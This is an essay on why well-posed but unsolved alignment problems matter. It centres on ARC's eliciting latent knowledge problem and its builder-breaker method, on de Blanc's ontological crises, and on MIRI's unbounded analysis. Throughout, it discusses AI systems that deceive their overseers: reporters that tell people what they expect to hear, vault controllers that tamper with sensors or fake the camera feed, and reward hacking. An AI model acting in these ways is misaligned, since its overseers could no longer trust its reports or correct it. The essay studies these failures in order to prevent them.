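# What Unsolved but Well-Posed Alignment Problems Are Worth

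## What makes an alignment problem well posed, with two examples

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Most papers offer a method or an experiment, but some state a problem and leave it open. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five problems, including reward hacking, where an AI system scores well on its stated objective by means its designers did not want, and scalable oversight, where people have to supervise a system without being able to check all of its work. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed four. Other papers examine a single problem at length. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, did this in December 2021 with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including things its human judges cannot check. Peter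 de Blanc had done it in 2011 with what he called ontological crises.

Some of these papers have been influential. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit Amodei and colleagues with turning philosophers' worries about advanced AI into a technical research agenda. EleutherAI, another research group, named its project *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* after ELK. But influence is weak evidence of worth. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), a catalogue of research on the safety of advanced AI, warns that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. A paper that solves nothing may still be useful, but it is less obvious how, and people in the field disagree about it.

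### The definition

A problem is well posed when people who disagree about the answer can agree on what would count as a solution or a failure. To be well posed, an alignment problem must specify the behaviour wanted from the AI system, the constraints a solution must meet, and a test that shows when a proposed method has failed.

"Make AI honest" has at most one of the three. Suppose a chatbot repeats a common misconception. One researcher calls this dishonest, because the correct answer was in the training data and the model gives it when someone phrases the question differently. Another calls it an ordinary mistake. The phrase does not settle who is right, and it does not rule out solutions too expensive, or too damaging to the system's abilities, for anyone to use.

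In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky called a problem well defined if it comes with "some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable", and cited John McCarthy for the idea. He had in mind theorem-proving and games with exact rules. He noted that such problems are trivial in one sense, since a machine with enough time could try every possible answer and check each one. Alignment problems lack this kind of check. For example, nobody has a mechanical way to tell whether an AI is telling the truth about things people cannot see. The tests researchers do have can show that a method fails, but a method that passes may still fail in a case nobody thought of.

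Mathematicians use "well posed" in a different sense, based on criteria Jacques Hadamard introduced in 1902. They apply it to problems of computing a solution from data, such as the later temperatures in a metal bar from its current ones. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Well-posed problem* lists three conditions: a solution exists for all data, it is unique, and it varies continuously with the data. Continuity here means that for any ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that data less than δ apart give solutions less than ε apart.

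An alignment problem does not have to meet any of these. ELK may have no solution. Christiano, one of the three people who posed it, gave perhaps even odds that a worst-case solution is possible. Or it may have many solutions, any of which would do. The two senses of "well posed" share only the idea that you should know what you are asking for before trying to get it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

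*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains its problem with a story about a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and devices for stopping thieves. The controls are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs them. Its main component is the predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show, given what it shows now and a sequence of actions the system could take. People judge whether the forecast video looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for action sequences that score well.

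People are judging the video rather than the room. If a sequence of actions replaces the diamond with a convincing fake or tampers with the camera, the video looks just as good as if the diamond had stayed where it was. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that get around every sensor, and because the owners would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

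The predictor, however, has to forecast the video correctly, including its later frames. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen will rip an hour later. A predictor that reliably forecasts such rips must represent the screen in some way, even while it forecasts an hour of normal-looking video. This is latent knowledge, meaning information that the model uses internally but does not reveal in its output.

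So the owners add a reporter to the predictor, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They have to train the reporter on questions with known answers, and the obvious source is easy situations, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is plain to see. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer truthfully in easy situations will still do so when the situation is too complicated for people to follow.

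Christiano and colleagues then describe two reporters that this training could produce. To make the difference precise, they assume that the predictor and the human judge each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The judge's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's network might have no such variable, and instead have a variable for each point in space that records what is there.

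- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the judge's. It finds the points that contain the diamond, checks which of the judge's options they fall under, and answers accordingly. It answers from what the predictor knows.
- The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a person would conclude from those, and gives that as its answer.

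The direct translator outputs *t*(*x*), the true answer in situation *x*, as far as the predictor can tell. The human simulator outputs *h*(*x*), the answer that a person would give after watching the video. The training set contains only situations that people understand, where *t*(*x*) = *h*(*x*). Both reporters therefore give the same answers throughout training and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss, since it reproduces the mistakes. The reporters give different answers only when *t*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) differ, and the owners wanted a reporter for those cases.

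Christiano and colleagues have no argument that a network must learn translation. They do find it plausible at first sight that translation is the more natural thing to learn, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening. ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its call for entries to a prize contest, that "We don't know how to do direct translation".

#### The problem without the story

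Christiano and colleagues also state the problem in general form. They start from an "unaligned benchmark", which consists of a model architecture *M*, a loss function *L*, and an algorithm that adjusts the model to make the loss small. A solver must supply a modified architecture that can also answer questions, and a modified way of training it.

When asked a question *Q*, the trained model should give an answer *A* that it does not unambiguously know to be worse than some other answer *A′*. The constraints are that training must use about as much computation as the benchmark, the model must run in about the same time, and it must do its original task about as well when nobody is asking it questions. These constraints make the problem much harder. Without them, a developer could use unlimited time and resources to teach people everything the predictor has learned, and have them label the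 difficult cases correctly. But if the safe system takes much more computation than the unsafe one, or does less, somebody is likely to build the unsafe one.

The test is whether anyone can find a counterexample, a coherent case in which the method gives a clearly bad result. The case may be unlikely. Christiano and colleagues apply a worst-case standard, under which any plausible case is enough to reject a method, and they organise their research as a game between a "builder" who proposes methods and a "breaker" who looks for such cases. For a wrong answer to count against the builder, the breaker has to argue three things:

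1. The model understands the question. It is enough, for example, if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
2. The answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question is about something concrete that people easily understand, and that the case is not a borderline one.
3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

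The fake diamond example meets all three conditions. A model that can predict what people say about diamonds and rooms understands the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" The thief has taken the diamond, so "yes" is wrong on any reading. The model also has the information it needs to answer, because it predicted the video correctly by inferring that a fake would be in the diamond's place.

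The conditions also exclude many questions. If an AI assembles a strawberry atom by atom, Christiano and colleagues do not require a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?", because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count. They do expect sensible answers about an ordinary chair, even from an AI that models the world as constantly changing fields and may have no notion of a lasting object. If nothing has happened to the chair, the AI should say that it is the one someone sat on a minute ago. If somebody has swapped it for an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nobody has touched it. The AI has to distinguish the ordinary explanation of what people see from one in which someone has deliberately made things look ordinary, but it does not have to settle what makes a chair the same chair.

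### Ontological crises

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer defined in the new one. He called this an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, its new model of the world may contain no atoms. Until it can translate its goal into the new model, it cannot tell which states of the world are better than others, so it cannot plan.

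ELK contains a similar difficulty. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and noted that this is closely related to ontology identification, the task of finding which parts of a model's ontology correspond to concepts people care about. But De Blanc's agent has to translate its own goal from an old ontology into a new one, while ELK's reporter has to translate facts from the AI's ontology into ours.

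The two problems also differ in how well posed they are. De Blanc states his aim, a systematic way to translate a goal between ontologies, and tries out a procedure on very small models. He checks it against a case where most people would agree on the answer. An agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places, and discovers that there are five. Presumably it should still go to the right-hand end. Even here he allows that, "stretching plausibility a bit", one step short of the end might do. He offers no way to tell a right translation from a wrong one for the agent with the temperature goal. He acknowledges this, writing that he meant "not to close the book" on the subject but to open it.

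### A matter of degree

ELK is more precise than that, but its problem statement depends mainly on the word "know", and Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of it. They list features that together would be strong evidence of knowledge. For example, some part of the AI's computation tracks the fact in question, and this tracking helps explain why the model performs well. They do not know how to test for such features in an arbitrary system, and they do not offer them as necessary conditions. For now, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

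The definition of the direct translator has a similar gap. It is clear when the AI and the human both reason with Bayes nets, but real neural networks are much messier. Christiano and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that a method that works for messy predictors has no obvious reason to fail on a tidy one. This is a reasonable basis for rejecting methods that fail on Bayes nets, but it doesn't define what a direct translator would be inside a real network.

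They also leave most proposals and counterexamples informal, and compare this to a mathematician skipping steps in a proof that anyone could fill in. They should always be able to give more precision on request, and if they couldn't do so for a counterexample, they would take that as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

Not all readers found the result precise. Holden Karnofsky, who urged people to enter the ELK contest, told them to expect "a pretty vaguely defined problem". While reviewing a draft, he had asked why some very basic steps would not solve it. The writers replied that they had expected readers to see why for themselves, and they changed the text. Editing can fix the part of the vagueness that comes from the exposition, but not the missing definition of knowledge.

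Christiano and colleagues argue that every method so far fails in a way nobody would dispute, so nobody has yet needed the definition to settle a disagreement. They add that finding a method whose failures *are* disputable would itself be significant progress. This seems right, but it means that ELK is well posed for rejecting methods and much less so for accepting one. If somebody proposed a method with no clear counterexamples, people could still disagree about whether it was a solution.

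Lists of open problems are even looser. Two of the four problems Hendrycks and colleagues set out, "Robustness" and "Monitoring", are whole areas of work. A researcher can contribute to monitoring for years without anyone being able to say that the problem is solved or that a given approach has failed outright.

### What the use might be

Supporters of this kind of work make roughly four claims for it. One is that researchers can use a well-posed problem to test proposed methods. Christiano and colleagues think they can examine many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and that knowing where a strategy could break helps experimenters decide what to measure. Another claim is that an unsolved problem shows how hard alignment is. Christiano and colleagues would count it as a good outcome if their game ended in a case that defeats every method they can think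 of and makes ELK look impossible.

The main effect could also be on people. ARC ran its contest largely to find researchers to hire, and de Blanc closed his paper with the hope that "other thinkers" would take up his questions. Finally, a view about which problems are central can guide decisions about money and effort. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) guessed that existing methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He said he chose to lead ARC again because its approach was the most promising single backup plan for that case.

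The opposing view is that such problems misdirect research. A precise problem can still be the wrong one, and it may attract more effort than it deserves because people can see how to start on it. Christiano and colleagues report that many machine learning researchers they have spoken to are sceptical of alignment theory because it seems to lack good feedback loops and to be too tenuously connected to real risks, and say they share many of these concerns. They think their own method avoids the worst of them, but they expect many of the questions that alignment theorists consider "to turn out to be subtly mis-posed".

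## The view that a posed problem tests proposed methods

If ELK is precise enough to reject methods, a researcher can learn that a method fails before anyone trains a model. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing models were too weak to show many of the failures they had in mind. They also worried that experiments might become easy only shortly before somebody urgently needed the answers. They wanted their game between a builder and a breaker to do what proof does in mathematics and experiment does in the sciences.

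### How the game works

A round of the game has up to five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a way the world could be in which the strategy might fail. The breaker fills in only the details that matter, such as how the predictor works inside and how the people who label the data reason.
3. The builder says which reporter they hope the training will produce in that case.
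4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
5. The builder can contest the case. They can ask for more detail and look for contradictions, or argue that the training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder can usually revise the reporter they were hoping for, but after that needs a new strategy.

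One person can both propose methods and try to break them, as Christiano describes doing in *My research methodology*, a post from earlier in 2021. He first tries to think of a failure that would defeat a whole family of methods. If he can't, he specifies a method from that family in more detail, which makes it easier to attack. A method that survived this process would be ready to implement, and he expected the practical work from then on to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

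A reader commenting on the post pointed out that computer scientists use a similar loop to generate programs automatically. They want a program *x* that behaves correctly on every input *y*, or in symbols ∃*x* ∀*y* *P*(*x*, *y*). They pick a candidate *x* and search for one input on which it fails, rather than checking every program against every input. They add that input to a list *Y*, look for a new candidate that works on everything in *Y*, and repeat until no failing input exists.

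In alignment, *x* is a training strategy and *y* is a plausible world. The comparison is weaker at the last step, because a computer can sometimes prove that no failing input exists, while a breaker who finds nothing may have run out of ideas. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments rather than a proof of safety, plus some years in which people try to think of a plausible failure and can't.

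### One chain of strategies

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy questions. This fails because the human simulator fits the data as well as the direct translator does. The builder would naturally look for better data next. If the owners had correct labels for some situations that would fool a person watching the video, the simulator would get those wrong and training would penalise it.

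#### Let the operator label the data

One way to get such labels is to have a trusted person run the vault by hand and try to fool other people. That person knows what really happened, so they write the labels.

Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9 to tamper with the picture. A watcher thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the watcher gives the same answer, which is wrong according to the operator's label.

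The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough watcher who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter catches flaw 9 and misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, in which case the direct translator also answers wrongly. So the direct translator has no advantage in training. Later, the vault's AI might exploit a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to any human. Even the most thorough watcher doesn't know this is possible, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

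#### Have AI help people understand more

The problem now involves something no person understands, so the builder proposes to improve people's understanding. AI assistants could suggest hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. An operator who has learned about the transistors can stage the attack and label the resulting example correctly. A reporter that uses only what people knew at the start will get that example wrong.

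The breaker answers that there is no particular reason why the assistants' work should take the same amount of computation as training the predictor. The predictor learned by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Nobody has to understand those adjustments, but the assistants have to produce knowledge that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it might take much less computation than training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

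ELK limits the computation a solution may use, so the assistants could run out before they have taught people everything the predictor knows. In that case, the bad reporter gives the answers that the best-informed people would give at that point. Nobody can catch it in training, and it fails on any attack that uses knowledge the assistants had not yet taught.

This counterexample depends on a claim about efficiency that may be false. If the builder could show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, the breaker would lose the round. Christiano and colleagues consider this a legitimate move but don't see how the builder would make the argument.

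#### Have people adopt the model that predicts best

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, perhaps people could use something like it to update their own beliefs. *Imitative generalization* builds on this idea. A developer searches through possible changes to people's model of the world. For each one, a network predicts what people would forecast if they adopted the change and had help from AI assistants. The search picks the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes people consider improbable. A person then uses the improved model to operate the vault and label the results.

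This works only if the improved model still represents things like diamonds and robbers. The builder hopes the search will add facts about transistors without changing how the model represents everyday objects. But the model that predicts best may have no variables for everyday objects, or may keep the variables and change what they mean. Someone who adopted it could forecast the video very well without being able to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

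Christiano had told a similar story in *My research methodology*, which shows how a builder can challenge such a story. In it, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video off the simulation. A fact connecting the atoms to people or diamonds would make the model more complicated without improving its forecasts, so the search leaves such facts out. Christiano noticed that this was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He repaired the story by noting that the AI would have to describe some of the world in broader terms, and that those terms could still be unfamiliar to people, so the difficulty returns.

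#### Ontology identification

People may be able to make sense of a strange model once they have it, even if they could never have discovered it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code of a simulation we live in, together with the program that turns it into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code themselves, but once they had it, they might work out within a few years which parts correspond to familiar things. The right answer might be obvious when they saw it.

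Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this hope, because they can't describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for every model the breaker might propose. So the owners still have a model that forecasts well and no reliable way to ask it about the diamond. The remaining task is ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues think the other main difficulty is that a predictor might contain learning or planning processes of its own. They are unsure whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of what is left to solve.

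The same kind of case defeats the procedure de Blanc tried out in 2011, which matches states in two models if they behave alike. Suppose the world is in state *X*, where a robber has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks like state *Y*. The procedure does best by matching *X* with *Y*, since this reproduces exactly what people expect to see, so the translation leaves out the robbery. De Blanc never said his procedure would work in the worst case, but Christiano and colleagues needed only a few lines to show that it doesn't, which is the kind of quick test they want the problem to provide.

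### Why debate and amplification would leave ELK open

The AI assistants in this chain have to be safe themselves, and researchers have proposed several ways to train them. In *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants, and developers train a better assistant to imitate the result. Both methods rely on tasks that people can break into pieces simple enough to check.

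These methods might fail because of their own flaws. A dishonest debater might win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a mistake that nobody can locate. Christiano and colleagues set such problems aside by assuming that the assistants do science well and report honestly, as far as their abilities and budget allow. The counterexample about cost still holds under this assumption. By 2021, after looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, Christiano thought the most severe were those that remained even if the methods worked.

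He gives a more specific reason in *My research methodology*. Gradient descent finds a model of the world by going through a huge number of videos. This process is much more complex than anything the finished AI can do while answering a question, and it has too many intermediate results for the AI to store. The work doesn't seem to divide into pieces that a debater could defend or a person could delegate. The developers must either refuse to use the resulting model and fall behind their competitors, or use it and depend on knowledge that the assistants can't check.

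In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalled an older example, in which people who each know only one language have to translate between two. A network can learn to translate from a large amount of text, but it is unclear what questions the people should ask each other. Christiano remembered discussing this example at a workshop in about 2016. At the time he thought amplification might reproduce the learning process itself, but he came to doubt this over the next two years. He admitted in 2021 that it still wasn't "super obvious" that the approach couldn't work, and that nobody had written up very clean arguments against it.

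So the case against debate and amplification is a plausible argument about resources, not a proof, but it is still useful to people who work on those methods. An experiment in which debaters win honestly on questions that people could eventually settle themselves would not address this difficulty, because it concerns knowledge that nobody can reach with the available resources.

### Some counterexamples are weaker than others

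If the data can't distinguish the two reporters, the builder can add a penalty based on how a reporter works internally. Christiano and colleagues try several such penalties, and the breaker wins some rounds more clearly than others.

A penalty on complexity favours the human simulator over the direct translator when the predictor is large enough. The translator has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor, so its complexity can grow with the predictor. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, which makes the penalty look promising, but that model doesn't grow with the predictor.

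A penalty on computing time is harder to defeat. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the video, whereas the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. The breaker can suppose that the training questions happen to need only easy human reasoning. This limits the simulator's running time, so a large enough predictor again makes translation slower. But a clever builder might find training questions hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule this out, and said this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones.

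They also consider penalising inconsistent answers. Suppose two situations are almost identical, but people can see the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only there looks suspicious. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues thought some way of cheating probably existed, but described their argument as "very far from watertight".

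These differences matter for the claim that ELK tests methods, because the results would not help anyone choose what to try next if every proposal failed for the same reason and equally badly. The actual results suggest that computing time and consistency checks deserve more work than a simple penalty on complexity.

### Reasons for the worst-case standard

Each counterexample describes a situation that could arise, but Christiano and colleagues offer little evidence that it will, and ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". They still reject the methods, partly because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon after AI passes that level. Any method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people has this weakness. The failures may be hard to study in weaker systems, so people might discover them too late to develop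 a replacement, especially if AI is improving quickly.

Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he wouldn't bet on waiting to learn from failures as they appear, because a model that hacks into a company to get reward and a model that tries to take over a government may differ little except in capability.

They also think the worst case may be easier to work on. It usually takes less time to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. And since the method is supposed to work everywhere, researchers can test it on very simple examples. Critics reply that real networks won't reason in such simple ways. Christiano answers in his methodology post that researchers are more likely to understand some part of a bigger, messier network, but less likely to understand every part. A bad reporter may need only one part that researchers can't understand.

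The standard also spares researchers from predicting what future networks will be like. Most methods for preventing deception depend on facts about what networks learn and how this changes as they grow. Christiano hoped to find a method that would work however those facts turned out. Many people told him that this was impossible. He put the chance of finding an alignment method with no plausible failure at 25–50%. He also thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

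### Ranking proposals by how much they reduce risk

Some readers of the ELK report found its worst-case standard strange. Alignment research aims to make a catastrophe less likely, so it seems more natural to rank proposals by how much they would reduce the risk. A strategy that produced the direct translator in most plausible worlds would be far better than one that almost never did, but the breaker rejects both.

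*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a 2021 post by the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, strengthens this objection by separating several reasons for assuming that things will go badly. One is that something is working against you. A misaligned AI will look for gaps in people's defences, so closing most of them achieves very little. Another is that most of the possible outcomes are bad. Gradient descent is not an adversary, so if half of the networks it might find are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk then depends on how common dangerous networks are, and showing that one exists isn't enough. Shlegeris wrote the post after noticing that he had been confusing the two situations himself.

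He doesn't discuss ELK, but both situations occur in the SmartVault. The system searches for actions that score well, so if its reporter has a blind spot, the search is likely to find plans that exploit it. Worst-case thinking is a reasonable guide to what will happen there. It is a poorer guide to which reporter training will produce, because gradient descent has no tendency to pick the most harmful one. When the breaker shows that the human simulator fits the data as well as the direct translator does, the owners learn that they could end up with the simulator, but not how likely this is.

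The best reply is that researchers can assume the worst case without expecting it. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, as Shlegeris points out, although they know usually nobody does. A method that works under this assumption also works when the eavesdropper sees less. If cryptographers can't find such a method, they learn that they have to stop people from reading the messages some other way.

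Ranking strategies by risk also requires probabilities that nobody has. A researcher couldn't say how often a strategy would produce the direct translator without knowing what future networks learn, and Christiano was trying not to depend on that knowledge. A rough ranking may still be better than none, particularly for a developer who has to choose a method soon.

Christiano and colleagues don't apply the worst-case standard to that choice. They say that a best guess at how to do ELK in practice would use many of the ideas they have rejected. They favour combining many different reporters and distrusting an observation if any reporter flags it as mistaken. So they and the critics mostly disagree about whether researchers should spend time improving methods that would probably work or looking for one that has no known failure.

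### What it means to pass the test

So far the game has mostly rejected proposals. How much we would learn from a proposal passing depends on how often the game rejects methods that would have worked. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are sound. The table compares two games that each reject 90% of the unsound proposals. One also rejects 30% of the sound proposals, and the other rejects 90% of them.

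| | 30% of sound proposals rejected | 90% of sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals that pass | 35 | 5 |
| Unsound proposals that pass | 95 | 95 |
| Chance that a proposal that passes is sound | 27% | 5% |

Passing the more lenient game raises a proposal's chance of being sound from 5% to 27%. Passing the harsher one leaves it at 5%, so the researchers learn nothing from a pass, and they also reject 45 of the 50 proposals that would have worked.

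In general, the odds that a proposal is sound after passing are the odds beforehand multiplied by

(share of sound proposals that pass) ÷ (share of unsound proposals that pass).

This ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7 in the first case and 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 in the second. A game that rejects most sound proposals can still be informative if it rejects an even larger share of unsound ones. If it rejected 90% of sound proposals and 99% of unsound ones, a proposal that passed would be about 34% likely to be sound.

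A rejection gives little information in any of these cases, because most of the proposals were unsound to begin with. In the more lenient game, a rejection lowers a proposal's chance of being sound from 5% to just under 2%. The counterexample is more useful because it shows the builder what to fix. The operator's labels, the AI assistants and imitative generalization were each an attempt to deal with the previous failure.

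Nobody knows the real rates, and they depend on what "sound" means. If a sound method is one that works in every plausible world, a valid counterexample never rejects a sound method. The only wrong rejections come from counterexamples that are subtly incoherent, like Christiano's atom-by-atom simulation, and the builder has a chance to point out the incoherence.

But if a sound method is one that would work on the systems people actually build, the rate of wrong rejections could be high. Christiano and colleagues note that some optimists about alignment expect training on easy questions to produce honest answers to hard ones, even from very intelligent AI. If those optimists are right, the game rejected a working method in its first round. Arguments on paper can't settle this, but experiments on trained models can provide some evidence.

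The rates also depend on how easily the breaker wins. Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is convincing enough to abandon a method. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows otherwise, which he called "a pretty low bar". Shah then gave a story that seems to work against any method, in which the AI learns a rule that works in every situation its designers considered but fails in one they overlooked. If the breaker could win with that story, no method would pass.

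Christiano said he starts roughly there, but then has to specify the rule, the situation, and why the result is a catastrophe. Sometimes the details contradict each other, and he drops the story. He agreed that deciding when a story has enough detail takes judgment. Shah liked the general approach but didn't think he could carry it out, because he couldn't reproduce Christiano's intuitions about which stories count.

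This is a problem when other people are supposed to use the test. ELK reduces it by requiring the breaker to show that the model understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer and had the knowledge to answer correctly. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC also listed the difficulties that a new proposal had to handle in its contest. A proposal had to handle all of them in the same test case unless the entrant could show that some were impossible or incompatible. For example, the predictor may be far larger than the human's model of the world. And after tampering, the AI may have connected the camera and controls to a convincing simulation, so that nothing the owners do later reveals the theft.

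ARC also suggested that breakers can challenge almost any proposal by assuming that the model chooses its answers strategically to minimise its training loss. An entrant could try that move and check a proposal against the listed difficulties without sharing Christiano's intuitions. The prizes were still at ARC's discretion, and ARC acknowledged that the rules of the game "aren't fully precise".

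## The view that unsolved problems show how hard alignment is

In ELK, the builder sometimes loses a round because a method would need too much computation. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, asked which problems would remain even with unlimited computing power. They concluded that people don't yet understand what they are trying to do in those cases. If they are right, an open problem is evidence about alignment in general, not only about the methods people have tried. An early example is De Blanc's paper on ontological crises, which he wrote at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called.

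### Problems that a bigger computer would not solve

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Unbounded analysis* explains the idea with chess. An unbounded solution is a program that would solve a problem if it had a large enough computer, even one too large to exist. Claude Shannon gave one for chess in 1950, in the first paper on computer chess. His program searches every legal sequence of moves, and the search is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No real computer could finish the search, and another 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

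In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He was writing about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton, and correctly concluded that it had a person inside. But part of his argument was that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the previous one, while chess moves don't. A faster machine wouldn't have helped Poe, because he was missing the idea of searching through possible moves. Yudkowsky thinks Shannon had an easier time mainly because Church, Turing and others had worked out in the meantime what computation is. He writes that someone who can't state even a solution that assumes unlimited computing power is "in some sense confused about the nature of the cognitive work" required.

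Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, used this idea to choose research problems in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He recommends making the task much easier, for example by assuming vast computing power and a very simple goal, and seeing what people still can't do. MIRI then kept the problems that mathematicians could work on immediately, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address, and that people had to solve before they could safely leave the rest to machines.

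His example is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond has a simple definition, carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but nobody knows how to write the program.

Soares compares the diamond problem with a task that brute force could handle. An indestructible box displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. A program could treat every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard those that contradict what the box has done so far, and give the answers that the remaining ones predict will score highest. It never has to examine the inside of a hypothesis, because each one outputs a predicted score. Diamond comes with no such score, so the program would have to look inside each hypothesis and find the carbon atoms, and the hypothesis could be any code that reproduces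 the observations.

Minsky noted in 1961 that a machine with unlimited time can solve any problem that comes with a way to check the answers. So when brute force fails, it is often because we have no way to check the answers. MIRI's method therefore tends to find problems that first need a good statement, because nobody has fully specified the goal.

Soares doesn't expect anyone to run an unbounded solution. He gives the example of Deep Blue, which never searched the whole game, though its programmers needed the concept of a search tree. He also points to probability theory, where mathematicians ran into paradoxes for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject firm foundations. MIRI's researchers were still arguing this way several years later. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) distinguish the engineering problem of building a learning agent from the problem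 of understanding "what it even means" to build one. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* says the answers to its puzzles "don't need to run".

Specifying an agent precisely can also let people show exactly how it fails. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that uses unlimited computing power to maximise the reward it receives. Yudkowsky considers it a watershed partly because, for the first time, people could point to a completely specified agent and show that its goals were not the ones they wanted.

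#### Where this kind of analysis goes wrong

Since nobody can run the code, some mistakes take longer to notice. Yudkowsky warns in particular against simplifying away the confusing part of a problem. His example is what MIRI calls the tiling agents problem, in which an agent designs its own successor and wants it to keep the same goals. The problem becomes trivial if the agent can simulate its successor exactly, but then the agent has to be bigger than the successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last. Yudkowsky therefore adds the requirement that the agent be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

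Researchers can also hide the difficulty in a symbol. A paper about the "ideal goodness" of a chess move may look rigorous until somebody tries to write code that computes it. Yudkowsky thinks that people can learn to notice this at a whiteboard and that one warning sign is a paper that was very easy to write.

In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell objected that assuming more computing power might make a problem harder. Soares replied that a program can always leave the extra power unused. Cannell explained that he meant the right algorithm might be harder to find. For example, the best algorithm for simulating an infinite universe would compute only what somebody is going to look at, and someone who assumes unlimited power may never think of it. This is a good objection, since people may have no unbounded solution because they have been looking in the wrong place, and the problem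 could be easier when approached from the practical side.

Soares and Cannell also disagreed about history. Soares argued that AI researchers in the 1970s could have called their complicated hand-written rules the best anyone could do, and they would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later found a general theory of reasoning with probabilities. He also imagined asking a programmer from the future how their AI builds its model of the world. He expected a clear explanation, and wondered whether Cannell expected to hear that it was just a big neural net they had trained for a long time. Cannell answered that Pearl's theory had replaced the hand-written rules in only a few fields, and that neural networks were replacing them in most of the others. For the AI systems of 2026, "a big neural net" is much closer to the truth than the clear explanation Soares expected. People did not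 need the missing theory to build capable AI, but MIRI cared about a separate question, which was whether people need it to build AI they can trust.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

The diamond program fails because it can't find the objects its goal refers to. In 2011, de Blanc worked on a small version of this problem, in which the agent starts with a model its programmers understand and then replaces it.

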